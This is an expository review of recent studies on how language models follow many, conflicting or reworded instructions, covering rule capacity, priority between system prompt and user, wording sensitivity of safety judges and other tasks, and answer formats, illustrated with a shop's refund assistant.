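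Kutomanov objects that such a test makes the task harder as well as longer, because every word has to fit into one coherent report with all the others. In his own test, a model applies rules to a text of random words, and each rule replaces one word with another. Every replacement has one correct result and doesn't affect the others. He defines instruction capacity as the number of rules at which a model still makes a given share of replacements correctly. At a share of 95%, GPT-4o mini's capacity was 37 or 38 rules. It fell to 18 or 19 when the text had as many words to replace as the test allowed.

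Kutomanov's sequel, *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026), separates three kinds of error. A model can lose its place in the text, apply a rule wrongly, or change a word that no rule covers, which he calls a misfire. The first study had not counted misfires. A reanalysis of those GPT-4o mini answers that had kept their line structure found more misfires than failed replacements, and over 20 times as many when only one rule was in force. These are counts, not rates, and a text may contain far more words outside the rules than under them, but they still point to a gap in ordinary testing. If the shop's owner writes that opened headphones are not refundable, the assistant may start refusing refunds for opened kettles, and a test that uses only headphones will not reveal it.

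The sequel also found that requests with the same load differ in difficulty, and that how much they differ depends on the load. This affects how capacity should be defined. Suppose a typical request has a 95% success rate, and half of all requests are easier and half harder by the same amount in log-odds. If that amount is 1, the average success rate is 93%. If it is 2, the average is 86%. When the typical rate is 50%, the easier and harder requests balance, so the average stays at 50% whatever the spread. Kutomanov therefore now defines capacity at a 50% success rate.

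By this definition, seven models from OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA have capacities of 10 to 36 rules. GPT-4o mini, one of the seven, therefore has a capacity of at most 36, although it had scored 37 or 38 under a much stricter standard, which should have given a lower number. The estimate evidently depends heavily on the statistical model behind it, so it is not a reliable guide to how many rules a system prompt can safely hold. The spread is also between different requests, so it does not measure run-to-run variance.

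*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) used a task closer to everyday prompts. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five of the rules concerned structure, such as the number of paragraphs, and the rest required or banned particular words. The experiment tested each number of rules in four formats and two positions, the system prompt and the user's message, with 20 trials per combination at the model's default temperature. The table gives the share of essays that followed every rule. Its last column shows how moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message changed the share of individual rules that the models followed.

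| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | Effect of moving 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% | No clear change |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% | −8.7 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% | +6.6 points |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% | +5.1 points |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% | −1.8 points |

The decline is again steeper than it would be if the model followed each rule independently of the others. In that case, Sonnet 5's 94% for ten rules would fall to 77% for forty, but the measured share was 24%, even though the added rules were easier on average than the first ten. As in IFScale, all the rules apply to one text, so part of the decline may occur because the rules become harder to satisfy together as their number grows.

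Eliav reports average compliance, which suggests where instability should be greatest. If all essays with the same number of rules had the same chance p of following every rule, the variance between runs, p(1 − p), would peak somewhere between 20 and 40 rules for Sonnet 5. At 80 rules it would be zero, because every essay breaks at least one rule, though not necessarily the same one.

### Placement and order

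Moving the rules to the user's message helped two of Eliav's five models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the other. Format usually mattered less, and no model reliably did better with Markdown headings and bullets than with plain text. But Gemini 3.5 Flash's compliance was 18 points lower with 40 rules in flowing prose than with the same rules in plain lines. Many of the failed answers to the prose version contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like internal checking of the rules.

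The order of the rules has no consistent effect on compliance. In IFScale, models broke late rules noticeably more often than early ones when the list had 150 to 200 entries, but not when it was short or extremely long. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, tested lists of two to ten compatible rules on five open models. They found no consistent relationship between a rule's position and compliance, and models generally followed rules in the middle at least as well as those at the ends. Rearranging a short list without conflicts probably helps little.

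### Contradictions and avoidable conflicts

No answer can be both at most 50 words long and at least 150. An answer can have exactly five bullet points and a section that lists assumptions, if the assumptions are among the five points, though a model may still fail to combine the two.

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, set out to separate logical contradictions from avoidable conflicts. They used 22 rules that a program could check, which form 231 pairs, and tested every pair on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperature zero. For rules A and B, they calculated

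interaction = P(A and B) − P(A) · P(B)

where P(A) and P(B) are the success rates of each rule alone. A negative value means that the pair fails more often than its parts predict.

In fifteen pairs, the instructions contradicted each other. Of the 216 pairs that a single answer could satisfy, about 12% failed significantly more often than predicted. This percentage is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval reported with it, 4.6% to 11.6%, does not include it. The results for individual pairs, given below for Claude Sonnet 4.6, are more informative.

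| Rules | First alone | Second alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON; first line of at most ten words | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Exactly five bullet points; a section of assumptions | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| A "Summary" line at the end; a line with a confidence score | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| Valid JSON; exactly three numbered citations | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| At most 50 words; a "Reasoning" heading | 100% | 100% | 40% |

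JSON, a strict data format that software can read, was the main source of conflict. It contradicts nine of the other rules outright, because a JSON object leaves no room for elements like Markdown headings or an opening "Answer:". It also causes avoidable failures, as when Sonnet broke the ten-word limit, evidently by putting too much on the first line, where a single bracket would have been enough.

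Conflicting instructions do not necessarily make behavior unstable. Sonnet never satisfied any of the first three pairs in the table, so its failure on them was consistent. It satisfied the last pair on some questions but not others, and such borderline pairs seem the most likely to vary between runs too. Anand and Chattaraj measured average compliance, so their data cannot confirm this.

Conflicts between instructions in one model don't reliably predict conflicts in another. The pattern of interactions was more similar across the three models than chance would explain, but the rank correlations were only 0.23 to 0.28.

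Anand and Chattaraj also combined rules at random into lists of up to 20. Average compliance with each rule fell from about 96% for a single rule to 60% for Sonnet, 43% for Gemini and 20% for GPT-5-mini for lists of 20. Some rules in these lists contradicted each other. Based on the study's inventory of contradictions, no answer to a list of 20 could follow more than 18 rules, and for many lists the limit is 16 or 17, so a perfect model would score between 80% and 90%. Conflicts between pairs of rules cannot explain the whole decline, however, because GPT-5-mini had the fewest such conflicts and its compliance fell the most.

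Elder and colleagues tried to predict such trouble with a conflict score. They removed outright contradictions and had a model answer each question several times with only two of the question's rules. A pair's score is the share of answers that broke at least one of the two rules. To score a whole list, they summed each rule's pair scores and averaged the sums. They present the results for Llama 3.3 70B as evidence that longer lists contain more tension.

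| Number of rules | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average conflict score | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 1.59 | 2.03 |
| Score divided by the number of other rules | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Correlation with compliance after correction | −0.79 | −0.63 | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.37 |

The middle row, which is not in the paper, shows that the average pair was equally difficult at every length. The score rises only because a longer list contains more pairs. The score also counts any failure, so a rule that is hard to follow by itself gets a high score in every pair. With two rules, Llama followed each in 88% of cases. If the failures were independent, Llama would break at least one rule in 23% of answers (1 − 0.88²), which is about what the team observed.

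The score does identify difficult lists, since compliance is lower on lists with high scores. Its correlation with compliance weakens as lists grow, which suggests that examining pairs of rules becomes less informative for someone writing a longer list. Elder and colleagues suspect that some conflicts arise only when three rules are combined, such as limits on the number of words, the number of sentences and the length of a sentence, and that the number of rules also has its own effect on compliance.

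The same study also tested a remedy in which the model rewrites its answer five times and then picks the version that appears to break the fewest rules. With ten rules, this raised Llama's average compliance from 66% to 70%. Always picking the version that did break the fewest rules would have raised it to about 75%, so the model often produced a better version than the one it picked.

### Which instruction wins

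Developers commonly train models to give the system prompt priority over the user, and the user priority over text the model finds with its tools. But a system prompt differs from a user's message in several ways. It comes first, the chat software marks it as a system message, and it often reads like a policy. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) varied these properties separately.

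Claude Opus 5 wrote their 1,080 scenarios, and the team reviewed them. The scenarios contain instructions that no reply could follow together, such as different spellings for the same field name. A program recorded which instruction each reply followed. The experiment covered 14 open models from three families, most with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 26 configurations. The percentages below include only replies that followed one of the competing instructions.

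| Family | First of two lines wins, same message | First of two lines wins, separate messages | Policy in the system prompt beats a later line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 72–90% | 25–48% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 80–95% | 23–63% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 75–76% | 53% | 63–76% |

When two conflicting instructions shared a message, the models usually followed the first one in every configuration. Putting the instructions in separate messages weakened this preference in every configuration and often reversed it. When a policy in the system prompt conflicted with a later instruction, both Qwen families followed the later instruction in most cases, while gpt-oss mostly followed the policy. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to prioritize instructions by their source, which may explain the difference, although the families also differ in other ways.

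Putting a policy in the system message sometimes made models less likely to follow it. Laddha and colleagues sent the same policy first, either as a real system message or as a user message labeled as the operator's policy. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed the policy over a conflicting instruction less often when it was in the real system message. This happened in all 26 configurations, with drops of 6 to 49 percentage points. One possible reason is that the chat software also puts its tool descriptions in the system message, beside the policy. The formatting tasks had no such tools, and no configuration showed a drop there.

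Short test prompts may also overstate how well a policy works. When the team placed the instructions inside realistic text, including an operator's prompt of about 200 words, the policy's success rate fell by 15 points for the larger gpt-oss model and by 30 for the smaller one. In the Qwen families, the rate rose for some configurations and fell for others.

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite effect of order within a message. It took detailed writing requests of about 140 words and added a requirement that contradicted an existing one. The models were more likely to follow whichever of the two came later. The two studies used different models, tasks and lengths of text, so either could be right about its own setting. An author who needs a model to follow one of two conflicting instructions cannot rely on its position without testing its effect.

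Longer lists of rules had no consistent effect on how models handled a conflict. Laddha and colleagues used ten sets of prompts with two to twelve rules and counted how often the reply followed either side of a conflict instead of ignoring both. With a single conflict, going from two rules to twelve raised this share by 10 points for Qwen 3 and 1 point for gpt-oss, and lowered it by 18 points for Qwen 3.5. Only the fall for Qwen 3.5 is clearly different from zero, and it may be specific to one layout, because putting six conflicts into the same twelve lines raised the share again. There is only weak evidence that the model families respond in opposite directions.

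The team sent most prompts three times but reports average rates, not how often the three replies agreed. When three or five instructions conflicted, the most frequent winner for a given set of sources in a given order accounted for only 44% to 70% of replies, which suggests that the winner can be hard to predict. The remaining variation comes from the scenario, the position of the task and chance, which the study does not separate.

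### Whether models mention the conflict

Some models are good at detecting contradictory instructions, which they could then point out. He and colleagues asked models whether an instruction contained conflicting requirements and scored them by F1, which combines the share of conflicts found with the share of reported conflicts that were real. DeepSeek-R1 scored 92% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 87%.

The same models often don't mention conflicts when they are just given a task. When instructions contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged the conflict in 45%, usually by asking the user which requirement to follow. Claude 3.5 Sonnet acknowledged conflicts in 32% of cases with one or two conflicts and 64% with five or six. These are average rates at temperature zero. In Laddha and colleagues' scenarios, a search for typical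 phrases found that at most 3% of replies mentioned the conflict or hedged.

Telling a model to check for conflicts first makes it flag them but also causes false alarms. With such a prompt, GPT-4o responded with a request for clarification in 96% of cases with a conflict and 40% of cases without one. The figures for Claude 3.5 Haiku were 84% and 22%. Newer models may request clarification more often, as OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra suggests, but this would also have drawbacks for the shop, because a customer cannot resolve a conflict between two of the owner's rules. The owner would do better to have a model check the system prompt for conflicts before deploying it.

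### What stated priorities achieve

If some instructions will still conflict, the owner can state which one takes priority. Laddha and colleagues tested this by assigning each of two conflicting instructions a number from 1 to 6 and telling the model to follow the one with the lower number. A model that ignored the numbers would follow the correct instruction about half the time, and the smallest Qwen models did little better.

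| Model | Follows the priority, of replies that chose an instruction | Follows the priority, of all usable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, reasoning off | 76% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, reasoning on | 95% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning on | 99% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94% | 72% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92% | 48% |

When larger models that reason before answering followed one of the two instructions, they nearly always chose the one with higher priority. But many replies followed neither instruction or did something the program could not classify. For instance, the gpt-oss models often asked for missing material instead of acting. Across all usable replies, no configuration followed the higher-priority instruction 95% of the time. The distance between the priority numbers made little difference, so there is little benefit in labeling two rules 1 and 6 instead of 1 and 2.

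The team sent each of these prompts only once, so the results do not show whether priorities make repeated runs more alike. Priorities might not have this effect if the order of the lines already led the model to resolve the conflict the same way every time. In that case, a priority label would improve validity by getting the model to follow the intended rule, but it would not improve reliability, because the runs already agreed. A label should improve stability most where the model would otherwise follow each of the two rules about equally often.

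Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 reorganize each list of rules once by grouping related rules, merging overlapping ones and noting which rule takes precedence in each conflict. For lists of 8 to 20 rules, this raised average compliance by 11 points for GPT-5-mini and 3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no clear change for Sonnet itself. Padding the list with extra words or only reordering it did not produce similar gains. The experiment did not test the priority notes separately, and it compared the reorganized lists with raw lists, not with prompts carefully written by a person.

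Giving one of two contradictory rules priority only decides which one the model breaks, even if the model always obeys the priority. Suppose the shop's prompt contains "Refund items returned within 30 days" and "Do not refund sale items", and a customer returns a kettle from the spring sale after ten days. The owner could add that the second rule takes priority, or he could replace both with a single rule: "Refund items returned within 30 days, except sale items." The single rule removes the conflict and shortens the list by one. General priorities remain useful for conflicts that the owner did not foresee, which is also why developers rank the broad principles in their model specifications.

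## Changes of wording and layout that keep the meaning

Even after the shop's owner has resolved every open question and conflict, he can write the refund rule in many ways. "Refund items returned within 30 days, except sale items" means the same as "Except for sale items, refund items returned within 30 days". He could also put either version in a bulleted list or between tags. In experiments, swapping a word for a synonym usually changes a model's behavior little. Rearranging a sentence changes it more, and some roundabout phrasings make models fail at tasks they can otherwise do.

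### Synonyms and sentence structure

Business researchers use language models to label texts. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, tested how much the labels depend on the wording of the request. They asked a model which of two business plans was more likely to succeed, running each of five wordings 20 times at a temperature of 1. A version with restructured clauses differed from the other wordings by 8.4 to 28.1 percentage points. Turning verbs into nouns changed the result by 16.5 points. Using synonyms changed it by only 3.2 points, which chance could explain.

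These figures all come from a single pair of plans, so the average effect on other texts could be larger or smaller. They are also small compared with the effect of changing the prompt's meaning. Asking for an environmental activist's view instead of an investor's moved the result by 69 points. In a separate test, GPT-4o's probability of choosing the first plan ranged from 68% to 92% across 100 identical requests.

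*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested the effect of rewording the policy given to a safety judge, a model that reads a record of what an AI agent did, together with a written policy, and rules the conduct safe or unsafe. The researchers changed only the policy's wording and left the record the same. Three people had to agree that each rewrite preserved six aspects of the policy, including the strength of its obligations, its scope and its exceptions. The study used hundreds of cases and subtracted the variation between identical runs.

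The table shows how often each judge changed its verdict. The first column of figures gives the rate at which verdicts differed between reruns of the same text at temperature zero. The other columns give the increase over that rate, in percentage points, after each kind of rewrite. "Structure" covers reordered clauses and switches between active and passive voice.

| Judge | Same text, rerun | Synonyms | Structure | Exceptions moved to the front |
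|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | −0.6 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 1.1 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 5.8 | 10.4 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −1.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 |

Replacing words with synonyms affected all five judges less than changing sentence structure, which agrees with the result for business plans. For three of the five, the most disruptive change was moving the exceptions out of their sentences and into a list at the start. In one case, an agent had correctly refused an illegal request. Under the original policy, the judge rated this refusal unsafe in every run, which seems to have been wrong. It rated the refusal safe after the exceptions were moved, even though none of them applied.

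In Weng and colleagues' results, replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of judges' verdicts, nearly always from unsafe to safe. For each judge, this was at least three times as many as any cosmetic rewrite changed. These results conflict with the paper's conclusion that judges respond about as strongly to cosmetic rewrites as to real changes of policy.

GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier-scale judge in the test, showed no sensitivity to wording beyond its variation between runs. However, the calculation could hide an effect of a point or two, because it subtracts the full disagreement between single runs, while the reference verdict is the majority of three reruns and so varies less than a single run. For any two of the other judges, both changed their verdicts on less than a fifth of the cases where at least one did. An owner therefore cannot assume that a wording that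 is safe for one model is safe for another.

### Negation and emphasis

Writers often hear that they should tell a model what to do rather than what to avoid. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this advice in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* by requiring answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, which a program can check. They asked each model 100 short questions three times in every wording. The averages below cover eleven models, including GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off and Claude Opus 4.8.

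| Wording | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |

In a second round, "Use no word count except N" scored even lower, at 18.7%, while the plain request scored 49.2%, almost the same as before.

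Negation alone does not explain the losses, because "do not fail to" worked as well as the plain request, and a purely positive sentence could also do badly. In a comparison of nine models, the plain request scored 54.9%, but "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" scored 36.7%. Zhan and colleagues attribute the differences to a mixture of length, word order and negation. The results also fit a simpler pattern that the study did not test. The wordings that contain the unbroken phrase "exactly N words" all did fairly well, and clearly better than the rest. That phrase may have been common in the models' training data.

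Emphasis had little effect here, as "never" scored less than two points higher than "do not". Weng and colleagues weakened "must not" to "should avoid". This changes the meaning slightly, but it moved verdicts by at most 6 points beyond the variation between reruns.

"Avoid" reduced compliance more when the requirement was to use a given keyword exactly once. Six models complied in 77.4% of answers with the positive wording, 55.3% with a direct negation and 44.3% with "avoid". Most of the failing answers omitted the keyword, as if the instruction had banned it. For actual bans, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) distinguishes understanding a prohibition from obeying it, and reports that prohibitions only partly suppressed the unwanted output.

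The effect of "avoid" reversed when the task was to return strictly valid JSON. Compliance was 20.6% with "avoid" and 13.1% with the positive wording. Both rates are low because the program rejected any answer with text around the JSON. A prohibition therefore does not always work worse than a request.

Human readers had little trouble with these sentences. All five people who checked them agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" requires exactly N words, but models complied 12.2 points less often than with the plain request. Asking a colleague whether two sentences mean the same thing will not reveal this kind of difference. The wording can also affect the choice of model, since Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with the plain request and fifth with "Use no word count except N".

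These are average success rates, so they do not show whether repeated runs of the same wording give the same result. Counting words without reasoning first is also unusually easy to disrupt. When any answer of 8 to 12 words was acceptable, the "avoid" wording lowered the success rate by only 8.8 points.

### Delimiters and templates, then and now

Delimiters are the marks that separate the parts of a prompt, such as colons, line breaks and tags. A template is the fixed text around the material that changes, such as "Question: … Answer:". The most striking results about both concern older models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Melanie Sclar and colleagues in which changing only separators, capitals and spacing moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In other work from 2024, Llama-2-70B-chat, released in 2023, scored 45 points lower with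 its worst prompt than with its best.

Those figures are out of date, and crude scoring may have inflated some figures of this kind. More recent experiments found much smaller effects. The most harmful paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on Romanou and colleagues' exam questions by less than half a point, and Eliav found no reliable advantage for Markdown over plain text. It is fairly clear that current models are less affected by ordinary paraphrases and changes between tidy layouts than the 2023 models were, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because no single experiment tested both on the same prompts.

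Layout can still matter in particular cases, as it did when Eliav gave 40 rules in prose to Gemini 3.5 Flash. When Weng and colleagues added irrelevant version numbers and review notes to a policy, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed. The highest figure was for GPT-5.4-mini, which changes 6.8% of its verdicts even when the text stays the same. The shop's owner could keep such notes in a separate file without losing anything.

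Developers now deliberately vary the layout of training material. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes training with three ways of presenting software tools to the model and three ways for the model to call them, nine combinations in all. The developers then chose Markdown as the default presentation because it used 18.5% fewer tokens than JSON. Training on varied layouts should make a model less dependent on any one of them, though the description includes no measurement of that effect.

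### What 132,000 prompt variants show

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, looked for words associated with stability in a much larger collection of 12,000 instructions for tasks such as programming, creative writing and mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten variants of each: two paraphrases, two with a different style, two with typing errors, two that buried the task in irrelevant facts, and two with added hedges such as "roughly". Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 prompts, and Grok-4-fast scored the 11 answers to each instruction from 1 to 100.

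Instructions with better answers on average also had answers of more even quality. The fitted line is

average score = 93.6 − 1.083 × standard deviation

and it accounts for 70% of the variance in average scores. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law. They then searched the instructions that were both better and steadier than the median for words that occurred unusually often. Two groups stood out. One consisted of technical terms such as "algorithm" and "specification", the other of explicit directions such as "compare and contrast" and "step-by-step explanation".

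However, word choice varies with topic. "Algorithm" mostly appears in questions about programming, so the comparison cannot show whether the word makes answers more stable or whether answers to programming questions are more stable anyway.

The scaling law also has a simpler possible explanation, related to the way variance shrinks as a success rate approaches 100%. Suppose all 11 answers to an instruction score 90. If one of them fails and scores 10 instead, the average falls to 83 and the standard deviation rises from 0 to 23. Occasional failures thus lower both quality and stability, without any deeper link between the two. The scoring method also creates some spread even among near-identical answers, because the judge was instructed to use the whole scale and to give different scores to answers that differed only subtly.

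The study's correlation between quality and steadiness probably comes mainly from a minority of instructions with very poor and erratic answers, and among typical instructions, better ones are probably hardly steadier. If quality and steadiness were unrelated, a quarter of the instructions, or 3,000, would beat the median on both. With a correlation as strong as the reported one and bell-shaped distributions, about 4,900 would. The actual count was 3,247, which is much closer to the first figure.

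Xie and colleagues also built a program to test the idea by adding technical terms and explicit directions to prompts. They compared the original and revised prompts on 2,000 samples for each of six tasks. The table uses the judge's scores. The last column, which is not in the paper, estimates how much the spread would have changed if it had depended only on the average score. The estimate uses the fitted line, in which each additional point of average score goes with about 0.65 points less spread.

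| Task | Change in average score | Change in standard deviation | Change expected from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | +6.8 | −4.6 | −4.4 |
| Programming | +6.1 | −5.2 | −3.9 |
| Format conversion | +3.9 | −3.4 | −2.5 |
| Mathematics | +2.8 | −3.0 | −1.8 |
| Health questions | −2.0 | −4.4 | +1.3 |
| Creative writing | −6.3 | −4.9 | +4.1 |

In the first four tasks, better answers could explain most of the gain in steadiness. The last two tasks are more informative because the spread of the answers halved even though the answers got worse. More explicit prompts can therefore make a model steadier without raising its success rate. But these two tasks also contradict the claim that better prompts produce steadier answers.

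The headline result, reported as a 40.7% cut in "variance" for programming, is actually a cut in the standard deviation, which fell from 3.24 to 1.92. The variance fell by about 65%. Both figures are based on Rouge-L, which measures how much of a reference text's word sequence reappears in the answer but does not check whether a program works.

The revised prompts also include details that the originals lack. For example, a request for a Python function that sorts a list became a request for one that uses Quicksort. The original left the choice of sorting method open, so any gain in stability should be counted among the effects of filling in missing requirements.

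### Why similar prompts can produce different answers

Two accounts try to explain the sensitivity from inside the model. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, start from hidden states, the lists of numbers into which a model converts a prompt and which each of its layers transforms in turn. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and let π(y | h) be the probability of the next token y. Over a short enough distance, a smooth function is nearly a straight line, so

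log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here g is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the log probability changes in each direction. A product of this kind can never exceed the product of the two lengths, a rule known as the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. To the same approximation, therefore,

|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If the gradient has length 0.02 and the hidden states are 70 apart, the log probability can change by up to 1.4, enough to multiply or divide the token's probability by about four. If the difference between the hidden states is perpendicular to the gradient, the probability does not change.

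Liu and Chu measured both lengths in 11 small models with at most 4 billion parameters, the numbers set by training. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last. An image-recognition network they examined for comparison moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers, but the language models did not do this for prompts with the same meaning. Typing errors separated the hidden states most, followed by changes of spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. Changing the order of tokens separated them more than substituting synonyms did, which matches the results for business plans and safety judges.

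A high limit allows a large change in probability but does not show that one occurs. The straight-line approximation may also fail over a distance of 70. Liu and Chu found, however, that models with lower limits tended to be less sensitive than others in the same family. They also found that forcing the two hidden states to be identical in one layer reduced sensitivity.

They also report that the template influenced the model's raw score for the next token more than the question did. Raw scores can all rise by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so this result does not mean that the template decides the answer.

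Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, divide the model's output among combinations of input words. Their example is the sentence "He is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner. To measure the joint effect, they hide words from the model and record v, the log-odds it gives to the correct answer. For two words, the interaction is

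I(green, hand) = v(both) − v(green only) − v(hand only) + v(neither)

For a larger set of words S, the same pattern of additions and subtractions runs over every subset S′:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) · v(S′)

Adding the interactions of all the sets to the score with every word hidden gives the model's exact output. This holds algebraically for any function, so it is not evidence that the model works this way. The largest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to approximate the output closely, which is better evidence.

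Qin and colleagues compared these interactions under templates that differed only in details such as separators and capitals. When the answer changed, about half of the important interactions switched from favoring the correct answer to opposing it, or the reverse. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of them changed substantially. An answer that stays the same after one rewording may therefore depend on quite different interactions, and a further rewording might change it.

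They summarized the changes in a score from 0, for identical interactions, to 2. Fifty open models scored between 1.27, for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and 1.75, for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Four factors lowered the score:

- further training on instructions and good responses
- a larger model
- a dense design, which uses the whole network for every token, as opposed to a mixture of experts, which uses selected parts
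- worked examples in the prompt

All four factors mainly stabilized interactions among a few words. Interactions among many words remained highly sensitive, which may be why no factor removed the problem. Sadrieh notes that in an earlier study of the Llama-2 chat models, the larger model was not more stable, and the spread between prompts was slightly greater at 70 billion parameters than at 7 billion. That study measured the spread of final scores rather than interactions among words, so the two findings on size are not directly comparable.

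### Worked examples in the prompt

Most people who write instructions cannot retrain the model or change its design, but they can add a worked example (a sample input with the correct response). When Qin and colleagues tested one to three examples, sensitivity fell in every model, and for most models the first example brought the largest drop. They suggest that one example is enough to show the task, so the model relies less on the template. Examples also reduced sensitivity when they paraphrased or reordered instructions for open-ended tasks.

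Wording still matters when the prompt includes examples. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) gave four models four examples each and tested them with many templates. The strongest model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 0.660 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct answer, up from 0.434 without examples. With examples but the worst template for each task, it scored only 0.469. These were base models, not yet trained to follow instructions, so a finished product should depend less on examples and gain less from them.

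For the refund assistant, a worked example would contain a complete customer message, the delivery date and the correct decision in the format the shop's software expects. It would show both the rule and the layout, but unlike a paraphrase, it would also add content. If the only example is a granted refund for a kettle, the assistant might become more likely to grant refunds. Two examples, one within the time limit and one past it, would reduce that risk.

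### Training models to ignore wording

A developer can also try to remove the sensitivity by training on several wordings of each task. Sadrieh and Štefánik compared the main methods for doing this on four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others that contained unfamiliar kinds of tasks. Some methods changed only how the wordings were mixed in each batch of training examples. PPCL added a penalty when two wordings led to different output probabilities, and CoIN rewarded similar hidden states for prompts with the same meaning.

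Training on varied wordings generally helped, but the gap between the best and worst prompts was still 40% to 57% of average performance. The simplest approaches usually did as well as the elaborate ones. In Llama 3.2 1B, using a single template in each batch raised the worst-template score from 0.210 to 0.363. PPCL made the Llama models' outputs more alike on familiar tasks, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks. CoIN made the model's representations of equivalent prompts more similar when the prompts were paired with the correct answer, but had little effect when the prompt appeared alone, as a user would send it.

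Sadrieh's thesis attributes part of the difficulty to training itself. Each wording produces its own update to the model's parameters, and for 57% of the parameters, at least two wordings produced updates in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages the updates, which cancels about a fifth of their strength. Sadrieh instead chose the direction for each parameter by a vote across wordings and discarded the updates that disagreed. In the two smallest models, this nearly halved the variance between wordings on individual examples. It had no such advantage in the two 8-billion-parameter models. The cause is unclear because those models differed in training method as well as size, with Sadrieh adjusting only a small set of added parameters in them.

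Consistent answers were not always correct. Sadrieh inspected six examples on which an ordinarily trained model had been especially erratic. With the new method, the model gave the same answer under every template for four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

All these models are far smaller than current commercial models, so the remaining gap of 40% to 57% should not be read as an estimate for them. The thesis also suggests that no single wording is best for every example or model. Different examples favored different wordings, so on average 54% of the gap between the best and worst wordings on individual examples disappeared in comparisons of whole datasets. When Sadrieh picked the best training template for each dataset, the choices for two models agreed on only about 30% of the datasets.

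## The form of answer the instruction asks for

An instruction can also prescribe the form of the answer, such as a yes or no, a score out of 100, or a list of checks followed by a verdict. Suppose that the shop's software accepts only "grant" or "deny", and that the assistant privately rates the case for a refund from 0 to 100 and grants the refund if the rating is above 50.

| Request | Ratings in five runs | Decisions | Self-agreement |
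|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle with a faulty switch | 55, 70, 95, 60, 85 | Five grants | 100% |
| Kettle with a small scratch | 49, 52, 48, 51, 53 | Three grants, two refusals | 40% |

The ratings for the faulty kettle vary by 40 points, but the decision is the same every time. The ratings for the scratched kettle vary by only 5 points, yet customers get opposite answers. A narrow form of answer can therefore make outputs agree without making the underlying judgment steadier, and can also turn a small variation into a different outcome. The hidden variation would affect decisions if the owner changed the threshold. At 65, the assistant would refuse the faulty kettle in two of the five runs.

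### Two options, five points or a score out of 100

Camuffo and colleagues asked three OpenAI models to judge the statement that one business plan was better than another. Each model answered 20 times in each of three forms. GPT-4o mini almost always said no when it could answer only yes or no, but it leaned toward yes on a five-point scale and when it gave a probability from 0 to 100. A test that used only the yes-or-no form would have found the model nearly perfectly consistent, even though its answers in the other two forms leaned the other way. Another model, o4-mini, was fairly consistent across the forms. The test used a single statement, so it does not show how common such reversals are.

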